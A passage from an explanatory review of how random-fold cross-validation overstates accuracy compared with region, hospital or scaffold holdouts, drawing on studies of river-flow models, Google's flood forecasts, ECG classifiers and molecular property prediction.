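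HYPER's results also show when a k-fold score can be extrapolated to fewer training basins. Suppose the error, $1 - \text{NSE}$, follows a curve $a + b/m$, where $m$ is the number of training basins. Fitted to HYPER's values at 10 and 70 basins, this curve predicts NSEs of 0.49, 0.53 and 0.57 at 20, 30 and 50 basins. The measured values were 0.48, 0.50 and 0.55. At three basins the curve predicts −0.20, but the measured value was −0.61. The method cannot predict the LSTM's accuracy at 20 basins from its values at 50 and 70. Fitting the curve to those values gives $a \approx -1.2$, but $a$ is the error approached as basins are added, and a squared error cannot be negative.

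### Training basins from a single region

Twenty training basins spread across Japan are probably more useful than twenty in a single region. Funato and Sawada tested this by dividing the 70 available basins into five regions, training on one region at a time, and predicting the same 17 test basins. For comparison, they also trained on random sets of 15 basins from across the country.

The regression version of HYPER lost only a little accuracy. The copying version did clearly worse when its training basins came from Tohoku or Hokkaido, the northern regions with heavy snow, where rivers swell when the snow melts. Training on basins in the west, which has less snow, did not have this effect. The LSTM was less accurate than HYPER, and its scores varied more between test basins. Funato and Sawada conclude that basins from one region can be enough to train a model for the whole country if they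 represent its climates.

This is weaker evidence about proximity than it appears. The test basins were still spread over Japan, so some probably lay in or near the training region, unlike in a region-holdout test. The LSTM had also already failed with 10 or 20 scattered basins, so its accuracy could not drop much further.

### How much of the LSTM's collapse is real?

Funato and Sawada tuned HYPER's settings but took the LSTM's from the initial values in published code, which had been used to train on hundreds of American basins. They kept those values the same whether the network trained on 3 basins or 70. The network always made 30 passes through the data. With batches of equal size, 30 passes through 20 basins give only a quarter as many updates as 30 passes through 80, so the network may have trained too briefly when there were few basins. They also replaced the original code's loss,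 which was based on NSE, with mean squared error so that both models would optimize the same thing. Mean squared error gives most weight to rivers with large, variable flows, so the network may have fit the others poorly.

An older experiment suggests that such settings matter. Gauch, Mai and Lin (2019), in *The Proper Care and Feeding of CAMELS*, trained an LSTM variant on random sets of 13 to 531 American basins, with three, six or nine years of records. They also varied the input window, the number of past days the network uses for each prediction. The table gives median NSE.

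| Training basins | 3 years of records | 9 years of records | Best window with 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 30 days |
| 26 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 30 days |
| 53 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 100 days |
| 265 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 365 days |
| 531 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 365 days |

The LSTM needed shorter windows when the training set was small. In an initial version of their study, Gauch and colleagues used the same window for all dataset sizes, and the LSTM compared less well with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on small datasets. When they chose the window to suit the dataset size, the two methods were about equal on small datasets, and the LSTM did better with more data. Funato and Sawada used a 270-day window throughout, although their training sets had at most 70 basins.

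The American curve is much gentler than the Japanese one. Even 13 basins with three years of records gave a median NSE of 0.43. But Gauch and colleagues tested each network on the basins it had trained on, in other years, so it had already seen how each test river responds to rain, and the scores do not describe ungauged rivers. The test also favors long records over many rivers. Thirteen basins with nine years of records (117 basin-years) scored 0.63, while 53 basins with three years (159 basin-years) scored 0.56. The order could well be different for ungauged rivers.

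The ranking of models also changed in the American study. The traditional hydrological model mHM, which other researchers had calibrated separately on each basin with nine years of data, was a strong competitor when the LSTM was trained on few basins. The LSTM overtook it at 53 basins, and its lead grew with larger training sets.

The Japanese averages may also exaggerate the collapse. NSE has no lower limit, so a few very bad draws can pull down an average over 100. If 90 draws gave an NSE of 0.5 and ten gave −10, the average would be −0.55, even though 90% of the networks had worked. NSE falls with the square of the error and KGE roughly in proportion to it, which may be why the LSTM's KGE rises at every step of the table while its NSE gets worse between 10 and 30 basins. Averaging probably doesn't explain the whole dip, because the root-mean-square error, which also grows in proportion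 to the error, was higher at 20 and 30 basins (4.49) than at 10 (4.03). Funato and Sawada suggest, but did not test, that a network with a moderate amount of data learns some real patterns but also fits noise.

The abstract gives the LSTM's KGE with 23% of basins gauged as −0.04, while the full results give 0.04. Both are close to zero. The abstract also compares this score with the 0.55 from the 12-fold test, which used different test basins. The fall from 0.48 to 0.04 on the same 17 basins is a fairer measure of the loss in accuracy.

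The largest limitation is that the LSTM had no prior training. HYPER drew on 43 models that hydrologists had developed over decades, while the LSTM learned only from the basins in the experiment, although its developers could have trained it first on basins in other countries. The experiment therefore represents an agency that trains a neural network only on its own few gauges. For that agency, it is good evidence that a 12-fold score is far too optimistic, even if better settings would have reduced the drop in accuracy. It provides little evidence about a team that starts with a network trained on thousands of basins elsewhere.

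### Should anyone train on so few basins?

Some of the researchers who introduced these networks to hydrology think the agency's approach is a mistake. In *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 150 papers on LSTMs for river flow and found that 122 had trained a separate network for each river. They argue that there is enough public streamflow data for everyone to train on at least hundreds of basins, even when they are interested in only one river. An analyst can then fine-tune the model to that river.

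Their main experiment is a learning curve on 531 American basins. They divided the basins at random into groups, trained a network on each group, and tested it on the same basins in a different decade. The groups contained one basin, about 11, 27, 53, 106, 177 or 266 basins, or all 531. Unlike Funato and Sawada, they chose new settings for the smaller groups, so poor tuning affects the shape of their curve much less. The median NSE kept rising up to 531 basins, and they expect even 531 to be too few. Traditional hydrological models, by contrast, did better when calibrated on one basin at a time.

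One reason lies in the network's arithmetic. The LSTM's prediction is a weighted sum of its hidden values $h_i$ plus a constant $b$, and each $h_i$ lies between −1 and 1. So the prediction can never exceed

$$\hat{y}_{\max} = b + \sum_i |w_i|$$

where the $w_i$ are weights that stay fixed after training. A network that has seen only one river sets this ceiling according to that river's past floods. Over the test decade, more than 6,000 daily flows were above the ceiling of the river's own single-basin network, and only 10 were above the ceiling of the network trained on all 531 basins. Few training units thus limit the size of the flood that the model can predict at all, which is a serious fault in a flood model.

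Kratzert and colleagues found that networks trained on a group of similar basins beat networks trained on a random group of the same size, though on average none of them beat the network trained on all the basins. That network did worse in some basins than networks trained on fewer, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which basins these would be. Their tests used rivers with records, so they do not measure how much diverse training basins help predictions for ungauged rivers.

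They also remark that it is trivial to beat a badly trained model, and by their standard the LSTM in the Japanese comparison, trained on 20 basins, is badly trained. HYPER's lead over it does not show that HYPER would beat a network trained on hundreds of foreign basins, and Funato and Sawada did not make that comparison.

### The dispute over Google's global model

If training on more basins always improved accuracy, a global model should beat one trained on a single country. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Multiple Basin Training Strategy Guarantee Superior Machine Learning Performance*, compared Google's global model, trained on 5,680 basins, with networks trained on hundreds of American or British basins. They took the predictions from earlier studies and compared them only on the rivers those studies had in common.

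| Rivers compared | Global model, median NSE | Regional model, median NSE |
|---|---|---|
| 32 American, with their own records in training | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 32 American, as ungauged | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 139 British | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Networks trained on single American basins also beat the global model, with a median NSE of 0.81. The preprint's text says the global model fell below 0.5 at 19 of the 32 American rivers, more than half, which cannot be true if its median was 0.76.

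Frederik Kratzert, who refereed the preprint, objected in *Review comments (v2)* (Kratzert, 2025) that the regional models used detailed national weather datasets, while the global model used coarser data available worldwide. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that poorer weather data can make an LSTM less accurate, as the 2023 study of global datasets found for American rivers. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the extra basins helped or harmed accuracy, so it does not support the preprint's main conclusion.

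Kratzert also pointed out that the British row mixed two kinds of test, since the global model was scored on ungauged rivers while the British network had trained on the records of the very rivers it predicted. In his reply, Tran (2025) accepted the correction and repeated the comparison with the global model's scores for gauged rivers, and the British model still scored higher. But he rejected the demand that all models get the same data, arguing that practitioners work with whatever data they have and care only about the final accuracy. A second, anonymous referee on the preprint's discussion page shared the concern about fairness and noted that the preprint combined the question of whether more basins help when the data are alike with the question of whether a local model with good local data can outperform a global model that lacks those data.

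Tran and colleagues also trained their own single-basin networks for 609 rivers around the world, using global weather data. They report that the best of five such networks at each river did better than the global model at 46% of the rivers. Choosing the best of five at each river favored the single-basin networks. Individually, the stronger ones did worse than the global model more often than they did better. One that also received the output of a calibrated hydrological model did worse at 61% of the rivers. However, the researchers had not tuned their networks.

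Kratzert thought that the global model's predictions in this test came from a k-fold run, in which each river was treated as ungauged. Tran answered that they came from the run trained on the rivers' own records, and the preprint's appendix describes them the same way. If so, a network trained on a single river with a long record can sometimes predict that river as well as one trained on 5,680 basins. This matters for rivers with decades of data, but not for ungauged rivers. For regions with limited data, Tran and colleagues recommend training on many basins.

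### Similar basins or more basins?

Both sides leave open whether it matters which basins one adds. For groundwater, Ohmer and Liesch (2026), in *Never Train a Deep Learning Model on a Single Well*, compared global and single-well networks on 2,951 German monitoring wells and found no systematic advantage for the global ones. They then cut the training set in steps of 500 wells, down to 451. Removing wells at random changed accuracy very little, while removing those whose water levels moved least like the others' improved it. Groundwater responds slowly and depends on local geology and pumping, so data from a distant well may add little. When they held wells out of training, the global network predicted reliably only those with similar dynamics. Even that test used some information about the held-out wells, because the researchers scaled each well's data using its own past levels, which would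 not exist for a site that had never had a well.

Funato and Sawada (2026), in *Data Quality over Quantity*, found something similar when they applied HYPER to 1,505 basins around the world. It was about as accurate when trained on 3% of the basins (about 45) as when trained on 90%. But its accuracy was low, with a KGE of 0.12 when trained on all the available data, compared with 0.56 in the Japanese 12-fold test and 0.54 for the same worldwide basins when HYPER could use their own records. HYPER's high k-fold score in Japan thus did not carry over to a varied set of countries, even though it had coped well with few Japanese gauges.

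Choosing the training basins carefully helped more than adding more of them. The KGE was 0.26 with five basins selected for their physical similarity to the target, and 0.31 with five selected by a model that had learned which basins share similar weights. These results do not mean that five gauges are enough for a country, because the method picked its five from a pool of 1,505, and a country with only five gauges would have no such choice.

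## What happens when a whole region is held out?

Holding out a whole region simulates prediction in a country with no river gauges, whereas random folds leave gauged neighbors around almost every test basin. Running both tests on the same basins with the same models shows how much of the random-fold score depends on those neighbors.

### The same American basins, tested two ways

Feng, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions*, ran this comparison on CAMELS, a public collection of 671 American basins. They used ten folds for the random-basin test and seven contiguous regions that together cover the country for the region-holdout test. Training and testing covered the same ten years, October 1989 to September 1999, and the scores are medians over the usual subset of 531 basins.

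They compared an LSTM, which learned the whole step from weather to river flow, with a hybrid model. In the hybrid, a neural network uses a basin's weather and attributes to set the parameters of HBV, a conceptual hydrological model that then calculates the flow. They programmed HBV so that the training algorithm can trace errors in the predicted flow back through HBV's equations to the network's weights, and the two parts train together on flow records alone. The table gives median NSE for the LSTM and the best version of the hybrid with two weather datasets, Maurer and Daymet.

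| Weather data | Test | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maurer | Random basins | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Maurer | Held-out regions | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Daymet | Random basins | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Daymet | Held-out regions | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The LSTM lost about 0.10 in NSE when its test basins had no neighbors in training, and the hybrid lost between 0.05 and 0.07. The difference was wider on KGE, where the LSTM fell from 0.66 to 0.51 with Daymet data and the hybrid only from 0.67 to 0.63. With Maurer data, the LSTM was slightly ahead on NSE in the random-basin test but clearly behind in held-out regions.

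Very little of the drop comes from having fewer training basins. Training on nine random groups uses about 604 of the 671 basins, and training on six regions uses about 575 on average. Suppose again that error falls with the number of basins $m$ as $a + b/m$. Even if more basins could reduce all of the LSTM's error in the random-basin test with Maurer data (1 − 0.65 = 0.35), going from 604 to 575 basins would raise it by only 5%, to about 0.37. The error rose to 0.45. Since the test basins, years, weather data and models were the same, most of the difference must come from where the training basins were. Funato and Sawada's one-region experiment in Japan could not isolate the effect of location.

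The shared time period may also raise the random-basin score. Neighboring rivers receive the same storms, so in a random fold the network trains on how nearby rivers responded to a storm, then predicts the test river's flow during that same storm. Holding out a region removes most of this advantage.

The LSTM's error rose by only 29%, far less than the fivefold rise in the made-up example with ten regions, because much of what it learns about runoff also applies to other regions. Even in held-out regions, its median of 0.55 was slightly above the 0.53 of mHM, the traditional hydrological model, which had been calibrated with data from all the test basins.

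### Some regions lose far more than others

A national median can hide a failure in one region. *Prediction in ungauged regions with sparse flow duration curves*, an earlier study from the same research group, gives scores for each of seven regions, which are about the size of Peru on average. For each region, it compares an LSTM trained on the other six with one trained on all the basins, testing both on later years. The drops are larger than those between random and regional holdouts, because a basin in a held-out region loses its own record as well as its neighbors' records. For the LSTM with the full set of basin attributes, the regional median NSE fell by 0.10 to 0.60, with an average drop of 0.22.

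The Southwest was the worst case. The LSTM's median NSE there was 0.74 when it trained on the region's rivers. When the region was held out, no version with the full set of attributes scored above 0.17. Most of the Southwest is dry and its rivers depend heavily on groundwater, so geology probably matters more there than in the regions the network trained on.

The basin attributes were part of the problem. In rivers with records, removing them lowered the median NSE from 0.74 to 0.58. But in the held-out Southwest, networks with only five attributes, or none, did better than the network with all of them. The full network had done very well in the random-basin test, but it had apparently learned relationships between attributes and flow that were wrong outside the regions it was trained on. A random-basin test cannot reveal such errors because its test basins resemble the training basins.

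Using fewer attributes does not reliably solve the problem. In the Northwest, the network with five attributes had a median NSE below 0.3, and the researchers found no way to predict which inputs would fail in which region. Averaging 18 networks (three sets of inputs, each with six random starts) avoided the worst failures and beat the best single set of inputs in five of the seven regions.

A small amount of information from the target region also helped. A flow duration curve gives the share of days on which a river exceeds each level of flow. It contains no dates, and hydrologists have estimated such curves for many regions that lack public daily records. When the researchers gave the averaged networks these curves for every basin in the held-out region, the national median NSE rose from 0.568 to 0.614. When they used curves from only one basin in ten and gave each remaining basin the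 nearest available curve, the median was 0.597, so a tenth of the curves provided more than half of the gain.

### Ten-year trends

Water planners also need to know whether a river's flow is rising or falling. Feng and colleagues calculated one value per year for each river, such as its mean flow or its high flow (the level the river exceeds on only 2% of days). They estimated the trend over the ten years with Sen's slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of years. A single odd year has little effect on this median. They then compared predicted and observed trends across basins using R², which is 1 when they agree perfectly.

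| Trend | Test | LSTM, R² | Hybrid, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean flow | Random basins | 0.87 | above 0.80 |
| Mean flow | Held-out regions | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| High flow | Random basins | 0.76 | above 0.70 |
| High flow | Held-out regions | 0.27 | about 0.77 |

The LSTM was nearly useless for predicting trends in high flow when its test basins were in an unfamiliar region, which the random-basin test did not reveal. Its daily NSE fell by only 0.10 in the same experiment, so a moderate drop in a daily score can accompany much worse predictions of the trends a planner needs. The LSTM tended to underestimate the strongest increases in flow. The hybrid's advantage for high flow did not extend to low flow, which both models predicted badly even in the random-basin test. The researchers suspect that HBV's simple groundwater equations are part of the cause.

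A few large rivers probably influence these R² values much more than the many small ones do, because the researchers measured trends in cubic meters per second per year. The comparison between the two tests is still informative because both use the same rivers.

### Why physical structure helps

Feng and colleagues attribute the hybrid's smaller loss to two restrictions. Basin attributes can affect the flow only through HBV's parameters, and HBV's equations limit what any set of parameters can do. One of those equations determines how much of the incoming water becomes runoff:

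$$P_{\text{eff}} = \min\left\{\left(\frac{S}{\theta_{FC}}\right)^{\beta}, 1\right\} \times (P_r + I_{\text{snow}})$$

$S$ is the water in the soil, $\theta_{FC}$ is the threshold for a full soil, $P_r$ is rainfall and $I_{\text{snow}}$ is the snowmelt entering the soil. The neural network sets the exponent $\beta$ for each basin. If the soil is half full and 40 mm of rain falls, $\beta = 1$ gives 20 mm of runoff and $\beta = 3$ gives 5 mm, and the rest enters the soil. A poor $\beta$ in an unfamiliar region can therefore make the runoff too high or too low, but the runoff can't exceed the water available. An LSTM has no such limit, because it mixes all its inputs at nearly every step and isn't constrained to conserve water.

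The researchers' maps of $\beta$ support this explanation. They show a similar pattern across the country whether the network trained on all the basins, on nine random groups or on six regions, with some differences in places such as the Dakotas and Florida. The relationship between attributes and parameters evidently carried over to regions where the network had no flow records. The hybrid never trained on evaporation, but its evaporation estimates also matched satellite estimates about equally well in all three tests, with a median correlation of about 0.84.

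Conserving water can also be a handicap. If a weather dataset reports too little rain, the hybrid cannot add the missing water, whereas an LSTM can learn to correct the error. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling differentiable process-based and data-driven models with diverse meteorological forcing datasets*, found evidence of this on rivers with records. Averaging the hybrid's predictions over several weather datasets tended to improve them in the same basins where the LSTM had beaten it, which suggests that weather errors had held the hybrid back. This advantage of the LSTM seemed to shrink in random-basin tests and even more in held-out regions, probably because errors in weather data vary from place to place. Part of an LSTM's accuracy on well-measured rivers may thus come from local corrections that do not help elsewhere.

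### Better models have not closed the gap

Li, Song and colleagues trained an LSTM and an improved version of the hybrid on each of three weather datasets and averaged the six predictions. For comparison, they also trained an LSTM on all three datasets at once. They repeated everything with three random starts, for a total of 378 trained models. They used the same seven regions as the 2023 study and spread each of the ten groups for the random-basin test across the country.

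The next table compares their best ensembles with single models. The single-model scores for known basins come from the same study, but those for random basins and held-out regions are the 2023 scores with Daymet data, from older versions of the models. The single-model columns therefore combine two experiments. All values are median NSE.

| Test | Single LSTM | Single hybrid | Best ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
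| Known basins, other years | 0.735 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Random basins | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Held-out regions | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The ensembles are better in every test, but they still lose 0.09 in accuracy between random basins and held-out regions, about the same as the single LSTM. Relative to the remaining error, the gap has grown, since the ensemble's error is 43% larger in held-out regions (0.30) than in random basins (0.21). The ensemble loses only 0.04 between known basins and random basins. A random-basin test therefore measures only the smaller of the two losses a forecaster in an ungauged region would face.

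Adding the hybrid to LSTM ensembles raised the median NSE by 0.02 to 0.03 for random basins and by 0.04 to 0.07 for held-out regions, the harder test. For example, adding three hybrids to an average of three LSTMs raised the score in held-out regions from 0.656 to 0.701. The comparison LSTM with all three weather datasets as inputs held the previous record on known basins, but it lost a lot of accuracy in both tests on ungauged rivers. These studies all come from the group that develops the hybrid, which has a reason to want it to do well. The LSTM's drop in accuracy is still convincing because the group's own LSTM matched another team's published result in an earlier random-basin test.

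Some regional scores are low for reasons other than holding the region out. In many basins of the Great Plains, even the ensemble reached an NSE of only 0.3 to 0.4. All kinds of models have done poorly there, and weather stations are sparse.

In an April 2026 preprint, *Better data or better architecture?*, Heudorfer, Gupta and colleagues raised the median NSE from an earlier 0.69 to 0.726 in a fivefold random-basin test on the 531 American basins. Most of the gain came from better descriptions of each basin, taken from satellite images, elevation maps and weather records, rather than from a better network. The best set of inputs also included the basins' coordinates. Coordinates can help a network recognize which training basins are nearby, which is useful in a random-basin test but could be useless or even harmful in a region with no training basins. Improvements like this need a region-holdout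 test before anyone relies on them in an ungauged country.

### Google's global flood model

Google publishes river flood forecasts for more than 80 countries, many of them with few gauges, so the choice of test has practical consequences there. In *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts*, Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2023) compared the gross domestic product of 117 countries with the total years of daily river flow data publicly available for each from the Global Runoff Data Centre. On logarithmic scales, the correlation was 0.611, so gross domestic product accounts for about 37% of the variation in years of data.

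Part of this correlation may reflect country size rather than wealth, because both quantities are national totals and a large country tends to have a larger economy and more rivers. The correlation also covers only published data. China and Ethiopia record daily river flow but don't make all of it public, according to *Prediction in ungauged regions with sparse flow duration curves*. A global model can't train on unpublished records, so the effect on it is the same as if the flow had never been recorded.

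The model is an LSTM that predicts flow up to seven days ahead. Nearing and colleagues trained and tested it on 5,680 gauges. For their main results, they divided the gauges at random into ten folds, so each test gauge came from a model trained on about 5,100 others. They also separated the data in time, leaving at least a year between training and test data. They ran three further tests with whole groups of gauges held out:

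| Split | Number of groups | What training lacks for a test gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Random gauges (main results) | 10 | The gauge's own record |
| Separate watersheds | 8 | All gauges in the same river system |
| Continents | 6 | All gauges on the same continent |
| Climate zones | 13 | All gauges in the same climate zone |

The watershed split matters because many rivers have several gauges. With random folds, a model can train on a gauge just upstream of the test gauge, and much of the same water flows past both.

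The main results cover floods of different return periods. A five-year flood is one that a river reaches once every five years on average. At each gauge, the researchers compared the model with GloFAS, the global flood forecasting system of the European Union's Copernicus program. They calculated precision (the share of predicted floods that occurred), recall (the share of actual floods that were predicted) and F1, which combines the two. The AI model had the higher F1 at 70% of gauges for two-year floods. For ten-year floods, its F1 was higher at 49% of gauges and at least as high at 76%. Its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the current day.

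The results for continents, climate zones and watersheds appear only in supplementary figures, as curves for a range of daily-flow scores. According to one caption, GloFAS does about as well as the AI model on certain metrics when the AI model's training data lack whole climate zones. The AI model's lead on those metrics therefore seems to depend on having trained on rivers with a similar climate.

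Nearing and colleagues have a case for their design. Their model never trained on the test gauge or the test period, and they also ran the stricter tests. Their comparison favors GloFAS, whose developers had calibrated it on 1,144 of the gauges and partly on the test years. Recalibrating GloFAS for every fold would have taken too much computing time. In the climate-zone test, GloFAS therefore kept its local calibration data while the AI model had no local data, so a tie is a respectable result. At the gauges where GloFAS had been calibrated, the AI model did about as well on KGE without their records as GloFAS did with them. Random folds also leave nearly as much training data as the operational model has, while holding out a well-measured continent removes a large share of it. A continental holdout may also be harsher than most real uses, since few countries lie on a continent without any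 gauges.

Random-fold scores can mislead people about places like Central Africa, where a river may have no gauge within hundreds of kilometers. The researchers also trained a second model to predict the flood model's F1 from a basin's geography, and used it to map the expected skill in 1.03 million watersheds worldwide. Because the second model was trained on the random-fold scores, the map probably overstates skill far from any gauge. The random-fold scores already differed a lot between continents. For five-year floods, the AI model's mean F1 ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific.

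### The dispute over flood scores

Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, argue that the published evidence did not justify deploying Google's model. They used the published predictions but changed the rule for counting a flood as correctly predicted. They did not criticize the split.

Li, Razavi and colleagues first object to the flood thresholds, which Nearing and colleagues calculated separately for each river's observed and predicted flow. Suppose a river's real ten-year flood is 500 cubic meters per second and a model always predicts 30% too little, so the model's own ten-year flood is 350. If the river rises to 520 and the model predicts 364, both exceed their own thresholds, and the flood counts as correctly predicted. Measured against the real threshold of 500, the flood counts as missed. Hydrologists sometimes use separate thresholds because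 they correct a constant bias and because an ungauged river has no observed threshold. Li, Razavi and colleagues accept the practice in general but think a claim about real flood warnings needs a test against observed thresholds.

They also object to counting a prediction as correct if it was up to two days early or late, even for estimates of the current day's flow. When they required the predicted day to match exactly, the median F1 for five-year floods fell from about 0.42 to under 0.20, even with the original thresholds. They consider ten-year floods too common to call extreme, so they pooled larger floods from all rivers and calculated, for estimates of the current day, how many the AI model missed and how many of its warnings were false.

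| Return period | Floods missed, original scoring | False warnings, original scoring | Floods missed, strict scoring | False warnings, strict scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
| 50 years | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 100 years | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

Strict scoring uses observed thresholds and requires the predicted and observed floods to fall on the same day. This is probably too strict for daily data, because a flood that peaks around midnight can easily fall on the neighboring day. The figures for 100-year floods are also very uncertain, because only about 260 of the 5,065 rivers had such a flood and its size is difficult to estimate from a few decades of records. But the AI model missed about two-thirds of ten-year floods even under the original scoring, which is a serious weakness for a warning system. It still beat GloFAS under both kinds of threshold,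 so the critique lowers the scores of both systems without changing which is better. The critics add that many countries have locally calibrated models, which would be a more demanding comparison than GloFAS.

Nearing and colleagues gave the critics feedback on a draft. The critics associate the Google team with the argument that aid agencies start to act at fairly low flood levels, so distinguishing a 20-year flood from a 50-year one matters little once a warning is out. They respond that Zambia's protocol uses a 20-year threshold and that the size of a flood determines whom to evacuate first.

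The dispute over scoring is separate from the question of how to split the data. The critics recalculated headline results that came from random folds, so their lower scores still describe rivers with gauged neighbors. For a river in an unmeasured region, the headline results could overstate accuracy because of both the scoring and the random split.

### Version 2 and its single holdout

In an April 2026 preprint, *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, Cohen, Amira and colleagues at Google described the second version of the model. They changed the network's design, added training rivers from an open collection called Caravan, and added forecasts from GraphCast, an AI weather model. They compared the two versions on about 1,220 rivers around the world, using NSE and the components of KGE for daily flow. They did not score individual floods, so their results don't settle the dispute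 about warnings.

Version 2 had a median NSE of 0.83 for the current day on rivers whose records were in the training data. Without those records, NSE fell by a median of 0.12, close to the 0.1 that Nearing, Gauch and Rothenberg estimated would be gained by putting a gauge on every river. A version without GraphCast scored 0.78 on rivers with records and lost 0.07 without them, so the more accurate model depended more on local records.

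The new network and the additional training rivers improved predictions for gauged rivers but not for ungauged ones. GraphCast improved both, but gauged rivers more. For gauged rivers, version 2's forecasts six days ahead were statistically as good as version 1's estimates for the current day. For ungauged rivers, this was true only of forecasts one day ahead. At seven days, GraphCast still clearly improved predictions for ungauged rivers, with a median NSE of 0.48 compared with 0.37 for version 1.

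However, version 1's scores for ungauged rivers came from random tenfold cross-validation, while version 2's came from a single set of held-out rivers. A reviewer of the preprint asked why the tests differed, how the team had chosen the held-out rivers, and why one split was enough.

The size and difficulty of the single holdout could change the main finding. If it removed many more gauges at once than one fold in ten does, each test river had fewer gauged neighbors in training, and version 2 had a harder test than version 1. That could have hidden a real improvement on ungauged rivers. If the holdout was smaller or easier, version 2 may not have improved at all. Running version 2 through the same ten folds would show which is the case, but not how either version performs in a region without gauges. That requires comparing them on the continent and climate-zone splits the team had already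 made for version 1.

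## Do medicine, chemistry and biology show the same gap?

Studies in medicine, chemistry and biology also find lower accuracy under stricter splits, but the size of the drop depends heavily on what the researchers hold out and which score they report. Hydrologists can compare tests on hundreds of basins, while researchers in other fields often have many measurements from only a few groups, such as 100,000 heart traces from five sources or thousands of drug responses from three cell lines.

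### Heart traces from new hospitals

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and doctors use it to diagnose conditions such as atrial fibrillation. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) combined 103,438 recordings from five public sources, three of them Chinese, one American and one mostly German. Each recording is a row, and the unit is the source, which may cover several hospitals. To assign 17 labels, the researchers trained two neural networks (a ResNet and a transformer), a logistic regression model and an XGBoost model.

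With five sources, they could check cross-validation against the accuracy it is supposed to predict:

1. They set one source aside to stand for a new hospital.
2. On the other four sources, they ran ordinary 4-fold cross-validation, which shuffles the recordings, and leave-source-out cross-validation, in which each fold is one whole source.
3. They trained a final model on all four sources and measured its AUC on the new hospital.
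4. They subtracted that AUC from each cross-validation estimate, so a positive error means that the estimate was too high.

They repeated this with each source as the new hospital. Both kinds of cross-validation train on three-quarters of the recordings on average, so training set size cannot explain the difference between their estimates. The table gives the average error in macro-AUC (the AUC averaged over the labels) and the standard deviation of the five errors.

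| Classifier | 4-fold, average error | Leave-source-out, average error | 4-fold, standard deviation | Leave-source-out, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.033 | 0.026 |

The 4-fold estimate was too high for every classifier. The leave-source-out estimate was close to right on average but usually varied more between hospitals. Leinonen and colleagues also combined bias and variation into one root-mean-square error, which was lower for leave-source-out with all four classifiers, though only slightly with the transformer (0.045 against 0.048). The 4-fold estimates of micro-AUC, which pools the predictions for all labels before ranking them, were too high by 0.06 to 0.18.

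"Close to zero bias" describes averages of only five errors. For the ResNet, a standard deviation of 0.137 implies a standard error of about 0.06, so the leave-source-out estimate could still have a bias of several hundredths in either direction. The transformer's −0.030 may arise because cross-validation usually underestimates performance slightly, since the final model trains on one more source than each cross-validation model.

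The researchers also trained on one source at a time, the most common situation in medicine, and compared the 5-fold score with accuracy at the other four sources. The 5-fold macro-AUC was too high in 19 of 20 combinations of source and classifier, by up to 0.13. Having more recordings did not reduce the overestimate. The largest source, with 43,814 recordings, had an average overestimate of 0.086 across the four classifiers, while the American source, with 8,892, had one of 0.011.

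Recordings from each source have recognizable traits, much like the background interference in Shulman's drone data. A network given only the ECG, age and sex identified the source correctly 96.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always guessing the largest source. Knowing the source helps a classifier predict the diagnosis, because about 38% of recordings in the largest Chinese source are labeled sinus bradycardia (a slow but regular heartbeat), compared with 3% in the German one. This shortcut fails at a new hospital, but the study did not test whether the classifiers used it.

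Some of the gap may come from differences in labelling rather than in patients' hearts. One Chinese hospital used a different coding system from the rest, so the researchers translated its codes with the help of two cardiologists and used a model to fill in a missing label on its abnormal recordings. Repeat patients may also have raised the 4-fold scores a little, because four of the sources do not identify patients and the same person could appear in both training and test data.

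### Molecule families

In drug discovery, each row is a molecule with a measured property, and the unit is a family of similar molecules. Chemists often split the molecules at random, which leaves close relatives of many test molecules in the training set. A split by family is harder to define than a split by hospital, because molecule families have no fixed boundaries.

The most common rule puts all molecules with the same *scaffold* (the core of rings and the links between them) on the same side of the split. Its effect varies a lot between datasets. The first row of the table comes from *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026), and the others from *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026).

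| Property | Measure | Random split | Scaffold split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage from blood to brain | AUC (higher is better) | 0.972 | 0.959 |
| Solubility in water | Root-mean-square error (lower is better) | 1.08 | 1.49 |
| Energy of dissolving in water | Root-mean-square error (lower is better) | 1.70 | 3.11 |

The tiny drop in the first row is weak evidence that the model can handle new chemistry. The dataset has 2,039 molecules and 1,102 scaffolds, an average of fewer than two molecules per scaffold, so holding out a scaffold often means holding out a single molecule. The large increase in the last row is also uncertain, because that dataset has only 642 molecules and the figures are averages of three runs.

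Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, compared splits more systematically. They trained 14 models on eight datasets of about 5,000 to 13,000 molecules, with tasks such as predicting whether a molecule blocks a liver enzyme. They made ten kinds of demanding test set and compared each with a random split. The scaffold split was not substantially harder than the random one. The hardest split used clusters, which they formed in four steps:

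1. They described each molecule by a *fingerprint*, a list of 2,048 yes-or-no entries that record which small substructures it contains.
2. They used an algorithm called UMAP to place the molecules on a two-dimensional map, with similar molecules near each other.
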